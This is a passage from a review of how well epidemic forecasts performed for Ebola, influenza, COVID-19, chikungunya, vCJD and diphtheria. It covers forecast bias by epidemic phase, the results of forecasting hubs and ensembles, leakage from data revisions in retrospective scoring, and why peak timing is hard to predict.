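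The bias score runs from −1, when the whole forecast distribution lies below the outcome, to +1, when all of it lies above. For the best version of the model, bias was about 0.12 one week ahead, 0.20 at two weeks, 0.30 at three and 0.44 at five. A bias of 0.44 means that on average 72 per cent of the forecast probability lay above the actual count, not that forecasts were 44 per cent too high. Prediction ranges were reliable one or two weeks ahead and poor from four weeks ahead.

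Funk and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the model worked with the logarithm of the transmission rate, which made very high values possible. Second, its estimates followed each past decline in transmission, but its forecasts did not project further declines. The second explanation probably matters more for the bias figures, because these depend on how much of the forecast probability lies above the outcome, not on how far above it lies.

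The simplest alternatives held up well. The table gives the average error of the median forecast, in weekly cases.

| Model | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks ahead | 3 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting transmission | 42 | 65 | 93 |
| No change in weekly cases | 47 | 61 | 71 |
| Constant transmission | 130 | 160 | 210 |

Refitting a constant-transmission model every week did not fix its forecasts, because the model still applied the same transmission rate to old and new weeks. Accumulating data did help to compare versions of the model whose transmission rate drifted over time. The ranking of these versions hardly changed after the first few weeks, so Funk and colleagues could have identified the best one early. They found out only afterwards that the version they had published during the epidemic was unreliable at every forecast horizon.

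### The RAPIDD challenge

In *The RAPIDD ebola forecasting challenge*, Viboud, Sun and colleagues (2018) ran a competition on simulated outbreaks, because in a real epidemic nobody knows the true number of infections or what would have happened otherwise. They generated four Ebola epidemics with a detailed model of Liberia's households and hospitals, added reporting errors, and released the data in five batches. Two batches usually fell before the peak, one near it and two after. Eight models produced forecasts after each batch. Control measures ended three of the outbreaks, and the fourth was still uncontrolled when the competition ended.

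| Forecast target | Result |
|---|---|
| Weekly cases, 1–4 weeks ahead | Median error 40% across models; 27% for a weighted average of the models |
| Final size | Errors of 260–800% after the first batch; 10–20% after the second |
| Size of the peak | From 0.15 to 600 times the true value after the first batch; errors of 18–100% after the second, usually with one outlier |
| Timing of the peak | Median error of 0 weeks in the controlled outbreaks, 8 weeks in the uncontrolled one |
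| Reproduction number | Estimates of 1.0 to 2.7 after the first batch, when the true value was 1.5–1.6; 0.18–0.22 too high on average over the whole challenge, with the largest errors after the later batches |

Final-size forecasts were therefore useless early on and good just before the peak, which is sooner than the Zika and SARS studies would suggest. It helped somewhat that the teams knew all four outbreaks would include control measures, which gave them reason to expect a decline. In the uncontrolled outbreak, this expectation misled them. Random noise caused a temporary dip in cases, most models treated it as a real fall in transmission, and every model's final-size forecast was too low.

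Across all final-size forecasts, the true value fell below the stated range 33 per cent of the time and above it 18 per cent, so forecasts that missed were nearly twice as likely to be too high as too low. Viboud and colleagues suggest this may be partly because transmission declined over time in the simulations. The forecasts were also overconfident, since ranges meant to contain half of the weekly counts contained 39 per cent.

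Two of the three most accurate models for weekly cases had only two parameters, and the top two were fitted only to recent parts of the epidemic. The least accurate model also had two parameters, but it was a logistic curve fitted to all the data from the first week onward. This agrees with the earlier calculation, where the choice of fitting period mattered a great deal when growth was changing. Viboud and colleagues also refitted the simulation that had generated the data, and even this model, which had the right structure, had an average error of 24 per cent on weekly cases.

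### Influenza in Singapore and chikungunya in the Americas

Ong and colleagues, whose particle filter is described above, began collecting data in late June 2009. They e-mailed 535 addresses, and 23 clinics agreed to send daily counts of patients with influenza-like illness. The first forecasts were very uncertain because the starting parameter ranges were wide (R0 could be anything up to about 6) and there were few counts to narrow them. By mid-July, the filter correctly predicted a peak at the beginning of August, but its size was, in their words, "grossly overpredicted". They warn that the correct timing may have been luck, and on some days the predicted date was off by up to a week.

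By the end of July, just before the peak, the forecasts had largely settled. The average error for the following week was about one patient per doctor per day, compared with a peak of about three such patients. After the peak, the forecasts followed the decline closely. The final estimate was that 13 per cent of people had caught the virus (range 9 to 19 per cent), and a separate antibody study of adults also gave 13 per cent. One would expect the early overprediction from the two problems described above. Wide uncertainty about growth raises the upper end of the forecast, and before the peak the clinic counts could not show whether a large or small share of infected people were seeing a doctor. Ong and colleagues had also assumed that nobody was immune beforehand, which they describe as a worst case.

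Early forecasts can also be too low. Escobar, Qiao and Peterson (2016), in *Forecasting Chikungunya spread in the Americas via data-driven empirical approaches*, studied a mosquito-borne virus that reached the Caribbean in 2013 and had caused more than 1.2 million reported cases by late January 2015. They fitted a linear, logarithmic, exponential or quadratic curve to each country's cumulative reported cases and added cases imported by air travellers. They made the first forecast in August 2014, refitted the curves each month until January, and scored every forecast against the count for February 2015.

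The August forecasts were considerably too low, and the later ones came closer each month. Several countries reported cases late or in bursts. Curaçao reported small increases at first and then large batches at irregular intervals, so even a forecast made three months ahead was wrong. As in Liberia, the apparent improvement reflects both more data and a shorter period to forecast. By January there was little left to predict, and the forecast of about 1.21 million cases for mid-February was practically the same as the number already reported in late January.

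Escobar and colleagues also found that reporting tended to fall off after the first explosive phase, a decline they call "surveillance fatigue". This can make an epidemic look as if it is ending, so they suggest that early data may sometimes be a better guide to the true number of cases than later data. If transmission were slowing, a forecaster would instead rely more on the later data, but the case curve alone does not show whether transmission or reporting has fallen.

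### Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease in Britain

Forecast ranges narrowed most for variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), a fatal brain disease that people caught from beef infected with "mad cow disease". Britons ate infected beef mainly in the 1980s and early 1990s, and the first deaths came in the mid-1990s. Forecasters did not know how long the disease took to develop, so the early deaths could have come from a small number of infections with a short incubation period or a huge number with a very long one. In 2000, epidemiologists' projections ran from several dozen deaths to 136,000 (Ingham, Agence France-Presse, 2003).

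In *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK*, Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues (2003) combined estimates of how much infected beef people had eaten with a flexible distribution for the incubation period. They fitted this model to vCJD deaths by year and age. Annual deaths had fallen from 28 in 2000 to 20 in 2001 and 17 in 2002.

| Deaths included up to the end of | Upper limit of the 95% range for future cases |
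|---|---|
| 2000 | about 50,000 |
| 2001 | about 7,000 |
| 2002 | 540 |

The best estimate from data up to 2002 was 40 future cases. The upper limit fell a hundredfold in two years. Ghani and colleagues attribute this drop entirely to the decline in deaths and the unchanged ages of the victims. If the incubation period had been very long, deaths would have kept rising.

The range widened again when Ghani and colleagues also fitted the model to a survey of stored appendixes. The survey had tested 8,318 appendixes for the abnormal protein that causes the disease and found one positive, which implied many more infections than the deaths did. The best estimate rose to 100 and the upper limit to 2,600. This result was a compromise between the survey and the deaths, which did not agree well.

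*Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, 2025) gives Britain's total as 178 cases, with none since a death in 2016. That is 57 more than the 121 deaths by the end of 2002, so the forecast of 40 was somewhat low and the forecast of 100 was high, though both ranges contained the outcome.

A later forecast with more data did worse. *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic* (2010) reports that Britain had recorded 167 deaths from probable or definite vCJD by the end of 2009. A 2010 projection gave a median of 390 further cases, with a range of 84 to 3,000, but there have been about ten. Roberts and colleagues attribute the projection's highest figures to the assumption that many people carried the infection without symptoms and would pass it on, for example through blood transfusions. No such wave of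 cases has appeared. The projection also covered later decades, but Roberts and colleagues now expect only 2.7 more cases on average.

They also tested their own model on past data, and it predicted too few cases instead of too many. Fitted to cases up to 2006, it predicted 6.8 cases for 2007–23, and there were 18. Fitted to cases up to 2010, it predicted 1.6 for the following years, and there were 6. The estimated average incubation period stayed near 12 years in both fits. The extra years of data confirmed the model's description of the main wave but did not correct its tail, which was too thin.

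### Limits that more data do not remove

Chance would make forecasts uncertain even if the forecaster knew every parameter exactly. Drake (2005), in *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases*, calculated how much the final size of an outbreak would still vary. In a simple model of an outbreak that is dying out, the standard deviation of the final size exceeds the mean unless people stop being infectious at more than 2.41 times the rate at which they infect others, which means an Rt below about 0.41. With Rt = 0.8, one case leads to an outbreak of five cases on average, counting the first, with a standard deviation of 13. Starting from 100 cases, the average is 500 and the standard deviation 134, so chance matters most in small outbreaks. Drake excludes diseases whose parameters change during the outbreak and those spread by mosquitoes.

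The turning point is difficult to forecast even in a large epidemic. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model to COVID-19 in Spain and concluded that a slowdown while cases are still rising does not show when they will peak, or whether control measures are strong enough to make them fall. The straight-line calculation above can be extended to show why. Suppose the weekly growth rate is 0.2 and is falling by 0.02 a week, so cases will peak in ten weeks. To predict this, a forecaster has to estimate how fast the growth rate is changing, which is much harder than estimating the growth rate itself. With s = 0.3 and 12 weeks of data, the 95 per cent range for the weekly fall is −0.01 to 0.05, so the peak could be four weeks away, or growth might not be slowing at all. With 16 weeks of data, the peak could still be anywhere from about six to 45 weeks away. Both ranges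 assume that the forecaster knows the current growth rate exactly and that it will keep falling at a steady pace.

Scarpino and Petri (2019), in *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks*, looked for limits on predictability without a transmission model. They measured how regular the ups and downs were in more than 25 years of weekly US data on nine diseases, including measles, influenza and dengue. Their measure, permutation entropy, records the order of the values in each short run of weeks. Three weeks can come in six orders, such as lowest, middle, highest. If counts rise steadily, only one order occurs and the predictability score is 1. If all six occur equally often, as in random noise, the score is 0. If only steady rises and steady falls occur, equally often, the score is 0.61.

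For most of the diseases, stretches about as long as a single outbreak were fairly predictable. But the predictability score fell for all nine diseases as the series got longer. If the rules of the system had stayed the same, the score should have remained constant or improved. Scarpino and Petri conclude that the rules were changing. As supporting evidence, they found that the weekly pattern of measles became less predictable after vaccination began in the 1960s. A forecaster with decades of records may therefore gain little from the oldest ones, for the same reason that a 16-week fit can be worse than a seven-week fit.

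The measure ignores the size of the counts, so it is a poor guide to how far off a forecast will be. Forecasts of weekly doubling and of 5 per cent weekly growth both score perfectly as long as cases keep rising. A forecaster who mistook one growth rate for the other would be right about the direction every week, but after eight weeks the forecast would be too high or too low by a factor of more than 170.

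## Errors in the rising and falling phases of an epidemic

The largest overpredictions described so far came from projecting early growth past the point where it slowed. Projecting a slow start into a period of faster growth gives a forecast that is too low, so testing whether forecasters generally overpredict requires forecasts from every phase of an epidemic. Several American and European programmes have collected weekly forecasts through whole waves of COVID-19 and influenza. These forecasts tended to be too low while cases were rising and too high while cases were falling.

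### Continuing the recent trend

Many forecasts in effect continue the recent trend, whatever model produces them. Suppose the weekly growth rate changes by a every week, where a is positive if growth is speeding up and negative if it is slowing. A forecaster measures growth over the last w weeks of complete counts and continues it for H weeks beyond the last of them. Then

ln(forecast / actual) = −a × H × (H + w) / 2

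As in the previous section, the error grows with both the horizon and the length of the fitting period. With w = 1 and a growth rate that changes by 0.1 a week, the ratio of forecast to actual cases is:

| Weeks after the last complete count | Growth slowing | Growth speeding up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 1.82 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 2.72 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 4.48 | 0.22 |

Reporting lag makes the error worse because the horizon H runs from the last complete count, not from the day of the forecast. If counts take a week to become complete, a three-week forecast reaches four weeks ahead. Around a peak, that forecast would be 2.7 times too high instead of 1.8 times. A nowcast can recover part of the lost week.

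Schoot Uiterkamp, Gösgens and colleagues (2022), in *The role of inter-regional mobility in forecasting SARS-CoV-2 transmission*, found this lag effect in Dutch COVID-19 data from the second half of 2020. Their model forecast infections accurately only during longer periods of unchanged restrictions. Accuracy dropped in the first week after a change and recovered the following week. They attribute the drop mainly to a lack of information about the most recently infected people.

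Over a whole wave, the growth rate rises at the start, falls below zero around the peak, and then rises back towards zero as the decline levels off. Forecasts that assume the current growth rate will continue are too low, then too high, then too low again. If the growth rate ends where it began, the errors average zero on a log scale, but the errors in case counts do not cancel because the forecasts are too high when counts are largest.

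### How a forecasting hub works

A forecasting hub collects forecasts from many teams in one format. Its organisers set common targets, such as the number of new cases in each American state in each of the next four weeks, and a weekly deadline for all teams. They store each forecast before anyone knows the outcome, so no team can revise it afterwards. For COVID-19 cases, the American hub asked for seven quantiles of the predictive distribution, which give a median and 50, 80 and 95 per cent prediction intervals.

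The organisers add two forecasts of their own, a flat baseline and an ensemble. The baseline's median for every coming week is the latest weekly count, and the width of its intervals is based on how far such forecasts have missed in the past. The baseline is too low whenever cases rise and too high whenever they fall, so a team that can tell which way cases are heading ought to beat it. For COVID-19 cases, the ensemble took the median of the teams' values at each of the seven quantiles.

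### US COVID-19 cases, 2020–21

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) scored 9.7 million forecasts that 24 teams made one to four weeks ahead between July 2020 and December 2021. The forecasts covered the country and its states, territories and counties. At state level, only seven of 22 teams had a better relative weighted interval score (WIS) than the flat baseline. At national level, 11 teams did.

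Lopez and colleagues used estimates of Rt to sort the weeks in each state into four phases, and compared the forecasts with what happened.

| Phase | Usual error | Forecast quality |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Too low | Worst scores for most teams |
| Peak | Too low for most teams, too high for several | Better than when cases were rising or falling |
| Falling | Too high | Second-worst scores for most teams |
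| Trough | Forecasts often predicted further falls | Highest coverage of the 95% intervals |

Overprediction therefore occurred in the falling phase. Even at the peak, most teams predicted too few cases. Teams often predicted a rise, but cases rose faster than they expected.

The baseline, which forecasts no change, beat most teams in the rising and falling phases, when that forecast was bound to be wrong. According to Lopez and colleagues, it scored better only because its intervals were wider. Suppose cases go from 1,000 to 2,000. The baseline gives a median of 1,000 and a 95 per cent interval from 300 to 1,700. A team correctly expects a rise and gives a median of 1,300 and a 95 per cent interval from 1,200 to 1,400. Calculated from the median and this one interval, the WIS is 557 for the baseline and 637 for the team (lower is better). The team scores worse, even though its median is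 closer, because its interval misses by 600 cases and the baseline's by only 300.

The bias in each phase needs careful interpretation, because Lopez and colleagues assigned the phases using what happened later. Suppose cases rise by 30 per cent in half of all weeks and fall by 30 per cent in the other half, and no one can tell in advance which will happen. The best possible forecast is centred near no change, so it will be too low in every rising week and too high in every falling one. Some bias of this kind is therefore unavoidable, and shifting every forecast up or down would not remove it.

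Across all phases, no team's 50 per cent intervals contained more than 36 per cent of outcomes at any geographic level. Coverage of 95 per cent intervals fell below 50 per cent during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. This overconfidence was avoidable, as the best-calibrated entry, an ensemble of machine-learning models called LNQ-ens1, achieved at least 90 per cent coverage at every level. But it stopped submitting in June 2021, so it was not tested in the Delta and Omicron waves.

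The hub's own ensemble made large errors in both directions. Its national forecasts missed a steep fall in January 2021 and a steep rise in December 2021, when only the one-week-ahead intervals contained the reported count. After case forecasts repeatedly failed during surges, the CDC stopped publishing them in December 2021. Forecasts of deaths did better, and most teams beat the baseline. People usually die some weeks after testing positive, so forecasters can use case counts to anticipate a rise in deaths, but traditional surveillance data contain no similar early signal of a rise in cases.

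### Winter infections, 2024–26

The CDC has run an influenza forecasting hub, FluSight, almost every winter since 2013–14. Its *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) covers 34 teams' weekly forecasts of hospital admissions. The teams submitted 53 models, and the CDC scored the 39 with enough forecasts. The ensemble ranked seventh and was one of 12 models that beat the flat baseline in every jurisdiction. In 2021–22, only six of 23 models beat the baseline overall, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024).

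The ensemble still performed poorly when the trend changed quickly. American admissions began to rise in mid-November 2025 and peaked in the week ending 27 December, at more than 40,000. The national ensemble's forecasts were too low during the rise in late December and too high during the fall in mid-January, and neither its 50 nor its 95 per cent intervals captured these changes.

The UK Health Security Agency makes ensemble forecasts of hospital admissions in England up to 14 days ahead. Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* that fewer influenza counts fell inside the forecast intervals in mid-November 2024, because admissions rose earlier than expected. Admissions were hardest to predict around the late-December peak. The agency paused its forecasts over Christmas, so officials relied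 on older ones while hospitals were busiest.

Kennedy and colleagues later reran their models for the whole season and measured how each affected the ensembles that included it. Around the influenza peak, the most harmful was a cubic regression, which tends to continue growth roughly exponentially. Models that predicted a flat line or a return towards the average did well, as expected if errors at a peak come mainly from continuing the trend. However, the cubic model was reasonable before and after the peak, so dropping it altogether would have removed a useful model for much of the winter.

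German forecasters made the opposite error before the peak in the same winter. Teams in one hub forecast hospital admissions for severe acute respiratory infections. Schienle reports that many of their models predicted curves that were too flat and turned down too early, in late January instead of mid-February. Forecasts for the weeks in between were therefore too low. The upward Christmas bias in some nowcasts, mentioned earlier, may have partly offset this error in early January.

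Forecasts based on past seasons can be too high or too low. The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University began the 2024–25 winter with COVID-19 forecasts that relied heavily on earlier winters. According to the group's review (Shemetov and Weber, 2025, *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*), these forecasts greatly overestimated admissions in states that had no winter wave. That winter's influenza season was the worst in the United States in 15 years, and most of the group's influenza forecast error came from the peak phase, the period between the first and last weeks in which admissions reached half their maximum. A model described in *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* overpredicted the peak in Canada of respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of chest infections in infants and old people. After the peak, it did better than the comparison models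 in most weeks.

RespiCast, which the ECDC launched in 2023, is the largest European test of these forecasts. In *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators*, Gozzi, Gioannini and colleagues (2026) evaluated two winters of forecasts for 26 countries, which predicted rates of influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infection one to four weeks ahead. The ensemble beat both the flat baseline and the individual models in most countries and most weeks. Its intervals were fairly reliable but tended to be slightly too narrow, and its advantage shrank in certain weeks. Gozzi, Gioannini and colleagues think this was probably because fewer teams took part, the epidemic changed, the data were noisier and reports came late. These results are good evidence that ensembles help, but they do not show whether the forecasts overpredicted, because total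 WIS and absolute error do not distinguish forecasts that were too high from those that were too low.

### The cost of revised counts

Forecasters in a hub start from the latest counts, which health authorities may later revise substantially. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) unintentionally gives an idea of how much this matters. It describes a Google system that automatically writes and improves forecasting programs. Tested on past data, the system's model had an average WIS of 26 for American COVID-19 admissions in 2024–25, compared with 29 for the CDC hub's ensemble. But the model used the final, corrected counts, while the ensemble's teams had only the counts available each week.

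In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) sorted the forecasts by how much authorities later revised the last available count.

| Later revision of the last count | Share of forecasts | Google model's WIS ÷ ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

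The ensemble and the Google model were equally good where the counts hardly changed. In the nine cases with the largest revisions, the ensemble's average WIS was 189 and the Google model's was 88. Bracher and Funk conclude that the reported improvement came from the corrected data. The comparison gives only a rough estimate of how much unreliable counts worsen an ensemble's forecasts, because the two forecasts differ in other ways too. The Delphi group's review also supports Bracher and Funk's conclusion. When Shemetov and Weber gave one of their influenza models the final counts, it generally beat all the others by a good margin.

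When Lopez and colleagues removed the weeks in which authorities had revised COVID-19 case counts, their results were essentially unchanged. Late and faulty counts make it harder to see that cases have started to rise or fall, but most of the error in the case forecasts must have come from changes that had not yet appeared in any count.

AI systems have since done well in real-time forecasting. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that a revised version of the Google system topped the American hubs' leader boards for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV in 2025–26. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes a model that rose from 24th of 27 in FluSight in 2023–24 to first of 36 in 2024–25 on absolute WIS, although it was 11th on relative WIS.

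### Errors an ensemble can and cannot correct

An ensemble does best when its members make different mistakes. Suppose three models forecast next month's weekly cases, and 1,000 occur.

| | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 700 | 560–840 |
| Model B | 1,000 | 800–1,200 |
| Model C | 1,500 | 1,200–1,800 |
| Median of the three | 1,000 | 800–1,200 |
| Pooled simulations | about 1,000 | about 600–1,700 |

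Only one of the three models has an interval that contains the outcome, so as a group they are overconfident. The ensemble in the fourth row, which takes the median at each point as the COVID-19 hub did, also has an interval that contains the outcome. That interval is no wider than a typical model's, but the errors of A and C offset each other. An ensemble that pools simulations from all the models, as the English one does, also has a wider interval when the models disagree.

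Now suppose that transmission falls, which no model predicted, and only 500 cases occur. All three models forecast too many cases, and so do both ensembles, whose medians are still about 1,000. Averaging cannot remove an error that every model shares, and it can hide the error because close agreement between models makes the forecast look more certain.

Teams in a hub are likely to make similar errors because they mostly use the same counts, with the same lag. Of the 26 models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated, only three assumed that social distancing or other behaviour would change during the forecast period. If a wave ends because people become cautious, or starts because a new variant spreads, nearly every model is wrong in the same direction. This would explain why the COVID-19 ensemble had better scores than the baseline in all four phases and still missed Omicron.

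An ensemble improves more on its individual models when those models differ more. For influenza in England, the operational ensemble's score was 58 per cent lower (better) than the average of the individual models. For COVID-19, which changed little that winter, the two scores were practically equal. In the German hub, the ensemble was among the best forecasts but did not consistently beat the individual models, unlike ensembles in earlier projects there.

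Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) report in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* that the CDC's ensemble was among the top forecasts in each of ten FluSight seasons, while no single type of model was consistently best. They also found that teams that had taken part in more seasons tended to forecast better, and the link was statistically significant in four seasons. An ensemble is a sensible choice for someone who cannot know in advance which model will do best. The COVID-19 hub also tried an ensemble weighted by past performance, but it did no better than the simple median. Lopez and colleagues think that the hub had too little history to set good weights, and that teams joined and left too often.

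### Why weeks-ahead results do not carry over to months

It would be a mistake to conclude from the hubs that a projection made while cases are rising will usually be too low. The same forecast can be too low at four weeks and far too high at four months. Suppose there are 100 cases this week and cases are growing at a rate of 0.2 per week. Over the next three weeks the growth rate climbs to 0.35, and it then falls by 0.05 every week. A forecaster who continues the rate of 0.2 gets these results:

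| Weeks ahead | Forecast | Actual | Forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 223 | 332 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 495 | 669 | 0.74 |
| 12 | 1,102 | 605 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 2,453 | 246 | 10 |

The same forecast would count as an underprediction if a hub scored only its first four weeks, and as one of the worst overpredictions in this field if it were evaluated after 16 weeks. Lopez and colleagues scored forecasts up to four weeks ahead, and even within that range the scores and coverage were worse at four weeks than at one.

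Hubs also score every week of every wave, including the troughs, when little changes and forecasting is easier. Modellers usually make long projections of a new outbreak because it is already growing fast. Its growth rate has to fall from a high positive value to below zero before the outbreak ends. Growth slows more than it speeds up, so the errors from extending the current trend no longer cancel, even on a logarithmic scale. This helps to explain how most West African Ebola projections could be too high even though most COVID-19 case forecasts made during a rise were too low.

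The teams also have information that is missing in a new outbreak. FluSight's teams can compare a winter with earlier ones, although those forecasting admissions have few normal seasons to learn from. The admissions data began in 2020, and the pandemic distorted the first two seasons. The baseline's intervals are based on its own past errors, which don't exist for a new disease. Assuming that behaviour will not change is also much safer for two weeks than for five months.

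The CDC publishes weekly FluSight forecasts with probabilities attached, but its outlook for the whole 2024–25 respiratory season, released in August 2024, described possible scenarios instead, according to its *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*. A good score in a hub is therefore evidence that a team can forecast admissions for the next few weeks, but little evidence that it could have projected in August how large the winter wave would be.

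## Peak timing and geographic spread compared with case counts

Health officials also want to know when cases will peak and where the disease will appear next. Modellers often regard both as easier to predict than case counts. This view has a mathematical basis, but it holds only under conditions that many epidemics do not meet.

### Why the peak date is less sensitive than the peak size

In the SIR model, an epidemic that starts with I0 infections grows as I0 × e^(rt) until it has infected a large share of the N people at risk. The peak therefore comes after a time of about

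t = ln(N/I0) / r

With a million people at risk, 10 initial infections and a doubling time of seven days (a growth rate of r = 0.099 per day), the approximate time to the peak is 116 days. If R0 is 2, solving the equations exactly gives a peak about a day earlier.

If a forecaster mistakenly sets N at four million, the forecasts of peak size and total cases will both be four times too high, because both are proportional to N. The forecast peak date will be too late by only ln 4 / r, which is two doubling times, or 14 days.

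| N too high by a factor of | Counts too high by a factor of | Peak late, 7-day doubling | Peak late, 16-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7 days | 16 days |
| 4 | 4 | 14 days | 32 days |
| 10 | 10 | 23 days | 53 days |
| 100 | 100 | 47 days | 106 days |

The advantage is smaller for slowly spreading diseases. Ebola cases in Liberia were doubling about every 16 days in August 2014, and at that rate a fourfold error in N shifts the predicted peak by about a month.

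The comparison also makes timing forecasts look better than they are, because it measures timing errors in days and case-count errors as a factor. If cases double every seven days, a forecast curve that rises 14 days too late is four times too low on any given date during the rise. A hospital that opened extra beds on the forecast date would open them two weeks late.

### When the formula gives the wrong date

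The growth rate r is in the denominator, so the logarithm does not reduce the effect of an error in r. If the forecaster's r is 20 per cent too low, the predicted peak moves from day 116 to day 145. With the infectious period unchanged, R0 falls from 2 to 1.8 and the largest share of people infectious at one time falls from 15 to 12 per cent. The predicted peak is then about a quarter too small and a month late.

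The formula also assumes that the epidemic peaks because it runs out of susceptible people. By late August 2014 Liberia had reported 1,550 cases, or about 3,900 with the CDC's correction for missed ones, and about 900 of those people would still have been infectious. For a population of 4.3 million and a 16-day doubling time, the formula puts the peak about 190 days later, in early March 2015. Weekly cases peaked in mid-September 2014, almost six months earlier. The date of a peak like this depends on when people become careful and when health workers isolate enough patients, and early case counts contain little information about either.

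In the RAPIDD competition, teams forecast the peak date well for the outbreaks that control measures ended, but unlike forecasters in a real epidemic, they knew that such measures were coming.

National peaks are even harder to predict when they combine several local epidemics, because a small error in counts can cause a large error in timing. Suppose one district peaks at 1,000 cases a week in week 10, another peaks at 1,100 in week 18, and the two waves barely overlap. The national peak is in week 18. A forecaster who gets both local dates right but puts the second wave 20 per cent too low will place the national peak in week 10, eight weeks early.

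The 2026 Ebola epidemic in Congo has a nearly flat national curve. WHO reported that weekly cases rose from 475 to 487 over three weeks in September and early October, while the epidemic was slowing in some areas and growing in others. North Kivu province had 13 per cent of all confirmed cases on 26 August. By 19 October it had 22 per cent, according to Xinhua's *Africa faces most geographically widespread Ebola outbreak on record* (2026). When a curve is this flat, the peak week depends on chance and on how quickly laboratories work, so a correct forecast of that week is mostly luck.

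### Influenza, dengue and chikungunya

Seasonal influenza is well suited to timing forecasts because it returns every winter, which gives forecasters many past seasons to learn from. In *Real-time influenza forecasts during the 2012–2013 season*, Shaman, Karspeck and colleagues (2013) made weekly forecasts of the peak week in 108 American cities. They used an ensemble filter to fit a transmission model to each new count, as Shaman's group later did for Ebola. By the last week of December, before most of the cities had peaked, 63 per cent of forecasts were accurate to within a week, and some reliable forecasts came as much as nine weeks before the peak.

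The forecasts did much better than guessing, which would come within a week of the peak about a quarter of the time if the peak were equally likely to fall in any of 12 winter weeks. They also beat methods that looked for similar past seasons. But more than a third of the forecasts in late December missed by over a week, and many German forecasts in 2024–25 also put the winter peak too early.

These results cover only timing, so they cannot show that timing is easier to forecast than size. Singapore's 2009 influenza forecasts allow a more direct comparison. They got the peak date right but greatly overestimated the peak's size, which fits the logarithmic argument unless the date was right by luck.

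The American government's dengue project tested forecasts of peak timing and case counts in the same seasons. *An open challenge to advance probabilistic forecasting for dengue epidemics* (Johansson, Apfeldorf and colleagues, 2019) reports how well 16 teams forecast the peak week, the number of cases in that week and the season's total over eight seasons in Iquitos, Peru, and San Juan, Puerto Rico. Skill varied greatly between teams and targets. Many forecasts were good by the middle of the season, but early ones had little skill, so the project gives little support to the idea that forecasters can predict the peak week long in advance. Skill was also generally lowest in the seasons with the most cases, when hospitals most need an early warning.

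A competition to forecast chikungunya in the Americas gave similar reason for caution about travel data. The American defence research agency DARPA asked entrants to predict cases across the region from September 2014 to February 2015. Del Valle, McMahon and colleagues (2018), in *Summary results of the 2014–2015 DARPA Chikungunya Challenge*, report that simpler models appeared to outperform models that included transport and demographic information. They think statistical models did better because they captured each country's reporting habits. Entrants were judged on reported counts, which depend on those habits as well as on where the virus travels, so the result is weak evidence about which models better predict the virus's arrival.

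### Diphtheria in Bangladesh, 2017

More than 625,000 Rohingya fled from Myanmar to Bangladesh between August and December 2017, and most settled in crowded makeshift camps. Diphtheria, a bacterial infection of the throat and airways, broke out in the camps in November. Finger, Funk and colleagues (2019), in *Real-time analysis of the diphtheria outbreak in forcibly displaced Myanmar nationals*, describe four forecasts they made for Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which ran the treatment centre.

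On 12 December the model forecast that cases in Balukhali camp would peak on 19 December, with 303 that day and a 95 per cent range of 122 to 599. Cases had already peaked on 10 December at 131, 94 of them in Balukhali. The forecast peak was nine days late and 3.2 times the camp's count on 10 December. On 19 December, Balukhali had 54 cases, far below the bottom of the range.

By the logarithmic argument, the forecast peak date should have been much closer to the actual one. If each case infected 3.5 others 4.5 days later, cases would double every 2.5 days, and setting the population at risk three times too high would delay the predicted peak by only four days. The more basic problem was that the forecasters could not tell how far along its curve the epidemic was.

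Shorter reporting delays were part of the reason. Early patients had come to the clinic a median of 13 days after falling ill, but from early December the median was two days. The forecasters adjusted recent counts using the earlier, longer delays, so they overestimated how many cases had yet to be reported.

The forecasts also depended on the assumed ascertainment, the share of infections reported as cases. Finger and colleagues could not estimate it from the early counts, so they assumed about 10 per cent, based on British records made before vaccination. When they later estimated it from the data, they got 3 per cent for Balukhali. A lower share means that more people had already been infected and that the peak was nearer. With this change, the model's forecast for 12 December indicated that the peak had already passed. But that result depended heavily on the last data point, which the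 forecasters had good reason to distrust, and this version predicted too few cases later in the outbreak.

Later forecasts were closer. On 20 December the model predicted 912 more cases by the end of the year, with a range of 367 to 2,183, and there were 616. On 26 December it predicted 270 and there were 252, but that forecast covered only a few days. Finger and colleagues calculated all these figures with the final version of their model, so the numbers MSF received at the time may have been different.

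The first forecast implied that 316 hospital beds would be needed. MSF provided 100 and never ran out, partly because staff treated mild cases in the community. The model was more useful for comparing age groups. It estimated that children aged 5 to 14 were at least twice as susceptible as younger children and adults, which informed the discussion about whom to vaccinate. Errors in the total number of infections largely cancel in comparisons between age groups or between places.

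### Arrival times along travel routes

Suppose an outbreak grows as I0 × e^(rt) and each infected person has a small chance w of travelling to a certain city on any given day. After T days, the expected number of infected arrivals is about (w × I0 / r) × e^(rT). It reaches one when

T = ln(r / (w × I0)) / r

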